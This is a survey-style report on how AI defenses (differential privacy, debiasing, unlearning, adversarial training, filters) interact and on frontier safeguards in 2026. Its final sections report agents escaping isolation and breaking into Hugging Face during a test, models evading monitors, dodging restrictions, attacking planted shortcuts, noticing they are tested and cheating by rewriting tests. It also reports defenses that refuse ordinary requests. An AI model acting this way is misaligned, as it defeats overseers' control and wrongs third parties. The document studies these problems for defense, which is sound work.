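The evidence on language models is mixed. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with only 82 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They compared the toxicity of its text after prompts about women and after prompts about men, and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to one that contradicts the stereotype.

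| Version of DistilGPT2 | Toxicity gap between women and men | Stereotypical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.018 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 0.016 | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 20 | 0.087 | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 10 | 0.079 | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 3 | 0.052 | 60.1% |

Differential privacy made the toxicity gap three to five times as large. The private models were no worse than the original model on stereotypes, but they showed only part of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning brought, or none of it.

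Srivastava and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping. Text with many female words produced larger gradients than text with many male words, and the difference grew under DP. But they trained with batches of 16, which leave a lot of noise per example, so a developer who uses larger batches might see a smaller effect.

The added bias fell when the model was also trained on a copy of the training text with the gendered words swapped, so that "she" appeared near "doctor" as often as "he" did. Each original sentence then affects two training records, which doubles its ε and weakens its privacy guarantee unless the developer treats the pair as one record.

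*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) tested VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining. The study counted how often each model preferred the stereotypical version in several sets of sentence pairs. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
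| CrowS-Pairs, nine kinds of bias | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| StereoSet, one word differs | 62.6% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
| WinoBias, pronoun depends on meaning | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, grammar settles the pronoun | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

VaultGemma showed the weakest stereotypes of the models compared on three of the four tests. Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakened the associations between groups and stereotypes. But stereotypes appear in many documents, and DP does the least to limit what a model learns from such widespread patterns. VaultGemma is also generally less capable, and the largest model in the comparison had the strongest stereotypes, so lower capability could explain part of the result.

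The advantage mostly disappeared when the models wrote text. On one set of prompts, the difference in how favorably VaultGemma described men and women was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for Gemma 3 1B. On another set, VaultGemma's difference was larger, 2.4 points against 0.9. The researchers also tested the models on multiple-choice questions and predictions from personal records, but the models often did little better than guessing, which can make a biased model look neutral.

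### How a defense against one risk changes the others

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects across a wider range of defenses. They measured nine risks, three each for safety, fairness and privacy. They trained 18 defended models by applying six defenses to three base models, and tested 14 more that other developers had released. The models had 1 to 13 billion parameters.

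The study compared each model's scores before and after the defense on the six risks outside the defense's own category. It repeated each test five times and counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Removing comparisons where both the risk and the change were very small left 166.

| Source of the defended models | Comparisons | Risk rose | Risk fell | No significant change |
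|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Released by other developers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

In all, 128 comparisons (77.1%) showed a significant effect, and about two-thirds of those effects were harmful. But harmful and helpful effects were almost equally common in the researchers' own models. The imbalance comes mostly from the released models, which differ in many ways and are less suitable for comparing defenses.

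Some of the statistically significant changes are tiny. One defense raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of agreement with stereotypes from 41.5% to 42.4%, which counts as a harmful effect. The five runs generated new answers without retraining the model, so the tests don't show whether a newly trained copy would behave the same way.

Other changes were large and depended on the method. NPO and RMU are unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget text it has learned. NPO lowers the probability of that text, while RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of it. On Llama 3.2 1B, NPO raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 37% to 50%, and RMU lowered it to 34%. Fine-tuning the same model on math problems for a similar number of steps lowered it to 35%, so further training alone probably doesn't explain NPO's effect.

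#### The one model with DP

Only one of the 32 models used DP, a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on European Court of Human Rights cases with ε = 8. Meng and colleagues compared it with a version fine-tuned on the same kind of data without DP.

| Risk | Without DP | With ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 72.8% | 85.1% |
| Questions based on stereotypes not refused | 53.7% | 72.0% |
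| Agreement with stereotypes | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Errors in recognizing stereotypes | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 79.7% | 85.5% |
| Average toxicity | 0.134 | 0.132 |

Failures to refuse harmful requests rose significantly, by 17% relative to the non-private version. The rises in the next two rows are also large compared with the variation between runs. Taken at face value, these results indicate that DP made this model less safe and somewhat more biased.

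However, the refusal figures are hard to believe because they imply that the non-private model refused about 80% of harmless requests but only 27% of harmful ones. Llama 2 7B is a base model that was not trained on when to refuse, so the automatic classifier may have mistaken confused or irrelevant answers for refusals. This result is a reason to test safety after private fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that DP itself reduces safety.

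#### Why weak tests miss side effects

Meng and colleagues found that a Mistral model revealed more email addresses after one safety defense. Direct requests for private information did not show this, because the model refused all of them both before and after the defense. But when the researchers used prompts such as "the email address of [name] is", sometimes with real names and addresses as examples, the share of correct email addresses rose from 33.8% before the defense to 54.1% after it.

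The direct questions tested whether the model would refuse an obvious request, while the extraction prompts tested whether it could recall the address. A score that is already zero can't show an improvement, and a growing leak may go unnoticed until someone uses a different prompt. Zhang and Mireshghallah saw the same mismatch between refusals and leaks after reinforcement learning.

The fairness tests on the Mistral model gave conflicting results in the same way. The model still refused every question based on a stereotype, but its rate of agreement with stereotypical statements rose from 19% to 49%. A developer who repeated only the refusal tests would have concluded that the safety defense had no side effects.

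### When a later defense undoes an earlier one

Developers often add defenses one at a time, for example by retraining a model after a bias audit and again when a new jailbreak appears. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how a later defense affects the protection from an earlier one. A defense conflict occurs when the later defense reduces the risk it targets but weakens the earlier protection.

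They used two defenses for each kind of risk:

- **Safety:** continuous adversarial training (CAT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor safe answers over unsafe ones.
- **Privacy:** NPO and RMU.
- **Fairness:** Unbias, which makes the model unlearn stereotypical sentences, and task-vector editing, which trains a deliberately biased copy and subtracts the resulting change from the model's weights.

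Pairing each defense with the four that target other risks gives 24 ordered pairs. The researchers tried every pair on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 144 sequences.

#### The relative regression rate

If S is a model's risk score, M₀ the original model, M₁ the model after the first defense and M₂ the model after both, the relative regression rate is

RRR = [S(M₂) − S(M₁)] / [S(M₀) − S(M₁)].

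Both scores in this formula measure the risk that the first defense targets. The denominator is how much the first defense reduced that risk, and the numerator is how much of the reduction the second defense reversed. A rate of 0 means the whole reduction survived, 1 means the risk returned to its original level, and a negative rate means the second defense reduced the risk further.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers applied DPO and then NPO. They measured safety as the share of attempts on 404 harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer, so lower scores are safer. DPO reduced the score from 0.6535 to 0.4670, and NPO then raised it to 0.5095. NPO therefore reversed about 23% of DPO's improvement, a relative regression rate of 0.228.

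NPO reduced the privacy risk from 0.7012 to 0.0562 but undid 23% of DPO's safety gain, so this sequence counts as a conflict. The model was still safer than it was at the start.

Of the 144 sequences, 57 were conflicts. In 81 others, the second defense reduced the first risk further, and in the remaining six it made no difference. Conflicts were most common when the fairness defense came first (30 of 48 sequences) and least common when the privacy defense came first (9 of 48). Only 31 of the conflicts reversed at least a tenth of the original gain. The researchers ran each sequence only once, so some of the small conflicts might disappear if they repeated the training.

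#### Adversarial training after debiasing

The most consistent conflict came from applying CAT to a model that had already been debiased. CAT reversed part of the fairness gain on all six models and with both debiasing methods.

| Model | Share of Unbias's gain undone | Share of task-vector editing's gain undone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64% | 58% |
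| Gemma 7B | 30% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 22% |

The bias score measures the distance from an even split between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. On Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.342 (a split of about 67 to 33) to 0.093 (about 55 to 45) with Unbias, then rose to 0.273 (about 64 to 36) after CAT.

Each percentage is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but chance is very unlikely to produce the same direction in all 12 sequences. DPO, the other safety defense, reversed some of the fairness gain in only five of its 12 sequences, so the problem isn't common to every kind of safety training.

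CAT alone changed the bias score by less than 0.04 on every model, so it seems to have restored bias that debiasing had suppressed rather than added new bias. Because debiasing and testing both used StereoSet, the models may have learned a narrow behavior that other training could easily disrupt. The test compares sentence probabilities, and nobody has shown that the same reversal would affect a task such as screening job applicants.

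The size of CAT's updates may matter more than its use of attacks. CAT's learning rate was 200 times DPO's, although learning rates aren't strictly comparable between methods. Fine-tuning the debiased models on harmless text with updates as large as CAT's would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include this control.

#### Adversarial training and privacy

CAT also made the models forget other recent training. Before applying any defense, the researchers had trained each model on facts about invented authors to test the privacy defenses on known text. CAT alone reduced the extraction score for these facts by 55% to 89%, while DPO reduced it by less than 3%.

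This result concerns different data from Song and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding in classifiers. Song and colleagues attacked the images used in adversarial training. The invented authors were in a dataset the model had learned from earlier, and CAT may have overwritten what it learned. To test the classifier finding on an LLM, researchers would need to attack CAT's own training examples. Those include ordinary conversations, which could be private if a developer took them from real users.

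#### Would DP conflict in the same way?

*Defenses at Odds* used unlearning for privacy, so its results may not carry over to differential privacy (DP). Later training can bring back text that unlearning had apparently removed, whereas a DP guarantee still holds after any later defense that doesn't reuse the protected records.

DP could still conflict with a defense applied before it. If a company uses DP to fine-tune a chatbot on customer emails, the guarantee protects the emails but doesn't preserve the chatbot's refusals or earlier debiasing. Neither study by Meng and colleagues tests this sequence.

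### Choosing the order

Reversing the order of two defenses can remove a conflict between them. The table compares the final scores for CAT and Unbias. Lower scores are better for both bias and attack success.

| Model | Bias, CAT last | Bias, Unbias last | Attack success, CAT last | Attack success, Unbias last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.23 | 0.04 | 32% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.27 | 0.10 | 34% | 23% |
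| Gemma 2 2B | 0.11 | 0.05 | 24% | 22% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 52% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.07 | 1% | 1% |

Debiasing last gave a less biased result on every model and lowered the attack success rate on four of them, though sometimes only slightly. But when the researchers debiased Qwen2.5 7B with task-vector editing after CAT, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 29%.

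A low relative regression rate doesn't necessarily identify the better order either. On Llama 3.2 1B, applying DPO and then RMU caused a conflict, with a rate of 0.310. In the opposite order, DPO slightly strengthened RMU's protection, with a rate of −0.058. Yet the final safety risk was lower when DPO came first (0.525, compared with 0.555). DPO had reduced the risk much more in that order, so the model was still safer after losing part of that gain. Developers should therefore compare the final models as well as the regression rates.

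Some defenses strengthened each other considerably. On Llama 3 8B, DPO reduced the safety risk from 0.705 to 0.529, and task-vector editing then reduced it to 0.199 while also reducing bias. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 66% to 63%, so the improvement probably doesn't come from a general collapse in ability.

### Opposing changes inside the model

Meng and colleagues suspected that a later defense can push a model's internal activity back in the direction from which an earlier one had moved it. They tested this idea in 11 of the sequences. For safety, the method works as follows:

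1. Find the direction u that separates harmful from harmless requests in one layer, using the same kind of averaging that Karvonen and Marks used for race and gender.
2. Push the activations along u and check that this changes the model's preference between complying and refusing.
3. Measure the first defense's shift along u, called a, and the second defense's shift, called b. If a and b have opposite signs, the second defense is working against the first.
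4. Combine the shifts across inputs and relevant layers as Σab/Σa².

If the first defense moves an activation by −2 and the second moves it by +0.5, the result is (−2 × 0.5)/(−2)², or −0.25, which means the second defense has reversed a quarter of the original shift.

The combined value was negative in all eight sequences where the earlier protection weakened, and positive in the three where it didn't. However, its size poorly predicted how much of the earlier gain was lost. One sequence had a value of −0.05 and lost 70% of the gain, while another had −1.32 and lost only 4.5%. The researchers chose these 11 sequences, so the sign may not match the outcome in all 144.

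To check that these shifts contribute to protection, they restored the activations along u to their pre-defense values and left everything else unchanged. In the layers they identified this way, undoing the shift made the model's preferences riskier. This shows that the defense relied partly on the shift, but not that reversing the shift causes every conflict.

*One Risk Down, Another Up* provides similar evidence from individual neurons. The researchers looked for neurons that raise one risk and lower another when their activity increases. In five cases where a defense had increased a second risk, they returned 52 to 165 of these neurons to their original activity. This reversed 21.5% to 94.8% of the increase in risk. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers, matched for typical activity, reversed less than 4%.

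That comparison makes it unlikely that changing just any similar group of neurons would have worked. But the researchers measured the risk by the probability of a single word, such as "Yes" or "Sure", rather than by complete answers. In some cases, most of the increase remained after they restored the neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute.

### Preventing conflicts during training

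The simplest way to keep a new defense from undoing earlier ones is to avoid changing the model's weights. A separate content filter or a warning in the prompt, like the one Google tested on Gemini, can't erase earlier training. If a defense must change the weights, the developer can try to protect the parts of the model that earlier defenses rely on.

#### Freezing selected neurons

*One Risk Down, Another Up* tests a method called Conflict-Aware Freezing. The developer identifies the neurons that affect two risks in opposite directions, then keeps their weights fixed while training the rest of the model as usual.

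In five cases, freezing these neurons offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the second risk. A figure above 100% means that the risk fell below its level before any defense. When the researchers applied NPO to Llama 3.2 1B with the neurons frozen, failures to refuse harmful requests rose from 37% to 42% instead of 50%, offsetting 63% of the increase. All five models still met the researchers' target for the original defense, and their MMLU scores stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the undefended models' scores.

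The published results cover only the risk that each set of frozen neurons was meant to protect against. Freezing could have changed one of the other risks, so a developer would need to rerun the full set of tests.

#### Penalizing reversals

The method in *Defenses at Odds*, Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention, lets all the weights change but adds a penalty when the second defense reverses a useful shift from the first. In simplified form, training minimizes

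L₂ + λ · Σ max(0, −ab)² / Σa².

L₂ is the second defense's usual objective, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a and b have the same sign, so the second defense can still strengthen the earlier protection.

| Model | Sequence | Earlier gain undone without penalty | Earlier gain undone with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then RMU | 31% | −5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, then NPO | 23% | −43% |
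| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then NPO | 70% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then NPO | 22% | −44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NPO, then CAT | 4.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unbias, then CAT | 53% | −8% |

A negative percentage means that the earlier protection became stronger. The second defense kept at least 96.9% of its own gain in every case. In the last row, CAT made the model as resistant to harmful prompts as before without undoing its debiasing, so the conflict was avoidable.

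These results are promising, but they come from six conflicts that the researchers selected. The examples that guide the penalty also came from the datasets used to measure the risks, so the method may protect less well on unfamiliar prompts. To use the method, a developer would need access to the weights, a copy of the model from before the first defense and a good test of the earlier risk. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may not have the earlier copy or know which defenses its developer applied.

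## The safeguards around frontier models in late 2026

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available, combine several defenses, including some outside the four techniques. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It lists model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (isolating it from other systems), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Adversarial training can be part of alignment, and a content filter is a blocking safeguard, but the list doesn't include differential privacy or bias auditing.

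OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection during research. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. To counter misuse of its released models, OpenAI trains them to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers around them, and later detects and disrupts abuse.

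### What developers report

A system card is a developer's report on how it trained and tested a model. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, along with earlier results for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 2.5. The Gemini result is from 2025 and may not apply to Gemini 4.

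| Model | Technique | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Adversarial training | Fine-tuning | Resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's test |
| GPT-6 Astra | Content filter | Training data | Removes some personal information |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Content filter | Prompts and outputs | Blocked every request in one of SecureBio's biology tests |
| Claude Fable 5 | Content filter | Prompts and outputs | Sent less than 5% of sessions to a weaker model at launch |
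| Claude Fable 5.1 | Content filter | Prompts and outputs | Blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 | Adversarial training | Fine-tuning | Adaptive injections succeeded 42% of the time on average, compared with 89% on Gemini 2.0 |

In its section on GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI says it filters the data to reduce personal information but does not mention differential privacy (DP). Filtering sets no mathematical limit on what the model can reveal about the text that remains. Given how much utility VaultGemma lost, though, OpenAI would have a strong reason not to pretrain its main models with DP.

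The contents list of OpenAI's card also has no heading on bias or fairness, though it has sections on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability.

#### Injection robustness

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker. In OpenAI's own test, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 0.21% of attempts, down from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The security company Gray Swan found a smaller improvement when it tested 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attack success rate was 8.5% on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, 8.5% works out to at least 0.6% per attempt, about three times the rate in OpenAI's test. The attacks were collected beforehand, so an attacker who adapted to Astra might do better.

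Most ChatGPT users don't get Astra by default. Since October 2026, the paid versions have used GPT-6 Sol and the free version GPT-6 Luna, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and Luna 95.80%. If all the models were given the same test, injections succeed on Luna 20 times as often as on Astra and slightly more often than on the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

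Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive injections against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario, but it is unclear from the summary whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic and OpenAI used different tests, so their rates can't be used to compare the robustness of their models.

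Robustness doesn't improve with every release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the GPT-6.2 models and responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a model resists 90% of attacks and a filter catches 95%. Of 10,000 attacks, 1,000 get past the model. If the two fail independently, the filter misses 5% of those 1,000, so 50 attacks (0.5%) succeed. If their failures overlap completely, all 500 attacks that the filter misses also get past the model, so 500 (5%) succeed, the same number as with the filter alone.

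In general,

share that succeeds = P(attack beats model) × P(filter misses it, given that it beat the model).

The last probability is 5% if failures are independent and 50% if they overlap completely. The difference matters even more when attackers can try again. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time if 0.5% of attacks get through, and 64% of the time if 5% do.

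The model and the filter can fail together when the same trick, such as writing in an obscure language, confuses both. An adaptive attacker looks for such tricks, so two layers whose failures seem nearly independent on a fixed list of attacks may fail together much more often in practice.

#### Evidence on overlap

There is little public evidence on how much the safeguards overlap, partly because developers often test each layer separately. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card without its production filters, so the results don't show how many successful jailbreaks those filters would have caught. Anthropic's early tests of Constitutional Classifiers did compare combinations of layers, and adding the classifiers to Claude's own training cut the attack success rate by about 96%.

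SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of requests, whereas previous models tested this way had refused all of them. Every version with production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

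In this case, the filter made up for the model's almost complete failure to refuse. Testing only the finished product would have missed that failure, which would matter if OpenAI turned the classifiers off for a trusted user. The 100% score doesn't show that the filter would stop jailbreaks, and SecureBio warns that they could bypass it.

Another test in the Astra card suggests that two defenses can overlap heavily. OpenAI gave agents workplace tasks in which they could cause harm by mistake, such as by making an unauthorized payment. It ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval.

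| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | Unwanted outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented 57% of the unwanted outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 12% with Astra. If it had also prevented 57% with Astra, Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes would have fallen to 1.4%. Astra's training probably already prevents many of the mistakes that the policy would catch.

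Google's warning about prompt injections showed no such overlap with adversarial training. In the calendar test, the warning helped the adversarially trained Gemini about as much as it helped the older model without that training. Overlap therefore seems to depend on the pair of defenses, and a developer has to test the two together to measure it.

### What jailbreak defenses cost

Extra layers of defense can also make a model less useful. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models with 11 jailbreak defenses that leave the models' weights unchanged.

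The table shows results for one defense of each type, averaged across the six models (three for the math test). The refusal columns include only complete refusals. The harmless lookalike prompts come from XSTest.

| Defense | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Math score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 72% | 1.0× |
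| PPL: a rule rejects improbable text | 17.6% | 43.8% | 16.5% | 72% | 1.1× |
| Self-Exam: the model checks its answer | 16.8% | 4.3% | 12.8% | 72% | 1.1× |
| Self-Defend: the model checks the request first | 2.3% | 26.7% | 43.3% | 44% | 1.0× |
| SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies of the prompt | 16.9% | 3.4% | 8.9% | 57% | 6.0× |

Of these four, only Self-Defend greatly reduced unsafe answers, and its side effects depended on the model. With Self-Defend, Llama 3.1 8B refused 4.4% of ordinary requests and its math score did not change, while Mistral 7B refused 67.7% and its math score fell from 55% to 1%.

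Zhang and colleagues recommend rule checks such as PPL for general-purpose assistants because they require little computation and preserve benchmark accuracy. Their own results weaken this recommendation, since PPL refused 44% of ordinary requests and barely reduced unsafe answers. The accuracy benchmarks did not reflect these refusals, apparently because PPL accepted nearly all of the benchmark questions.

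However, the safety test used plain harmful questions instead of jailbreaks. PPL and SmoothLLM are meant for attacks that contain strange strings of characters, so the test probably understates their benefit.

A defense can also reduce accuracy in some subjects but not others. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, left math scores almost unchanged but cut average accuracy from 48% to 15% on health questions and from 29% to 9% on law questions. It may have blocked correct answers because it classified medical and legal advice as risky. The share of unsafe answers fell only from 18.5% to 17.7%.

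These results come from small models and mostly older defenses, so they are a poor guide to the drawbacks of safeguards on frontier models. The latest Constitutional Classifiers, for example, refuse very little ordinary traffic and need little extra computation.

### Harm without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards for the test, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

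None of the four techniques was aimed at this behavior. DP and bias audits don't apply because the break-in didn't involve memorized training data or unequal treatment of groups. Adversarial training doesn't apply directly either, because no outsider was attacking these agents. A developer could run a similar search for situations in which an agent oversteps its task, but the attacker would need a goal other than planting instructions, which is GPT-Red's usual one.

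Of the four mitigations, content filtering is the most relevant to the incident, because a cybersecurity filter might have blocked some of the agents' commands. But such filters don't reliably distinguish authorized security work from a real attack. The incident also doesn't show whether OpenAI's production filters would have stopped the agents, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards.

OpenAI responded mainly with stricter isolation and with monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. It also penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training. To test whether the training carries over to new situations, OpenAI gave models very hard security problems and planted a shortcut outside the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

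Astra improved greatly on one narrow test, but OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit. In another test, with lower stakes, Astra tried to get around a restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

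Agents also cheat on more ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, measures how often they do so across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The two Gemini models' cheating rates differ by a factor of almost eight, so the developer alone is a weak predictor of how often a model will cheat. The four techniques could easily miss this behavior. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that its program passes doesn't leak private data, obey a planted instruction or treat any group unfairly, and a filter for dangerous content would have only ordinary code to check.
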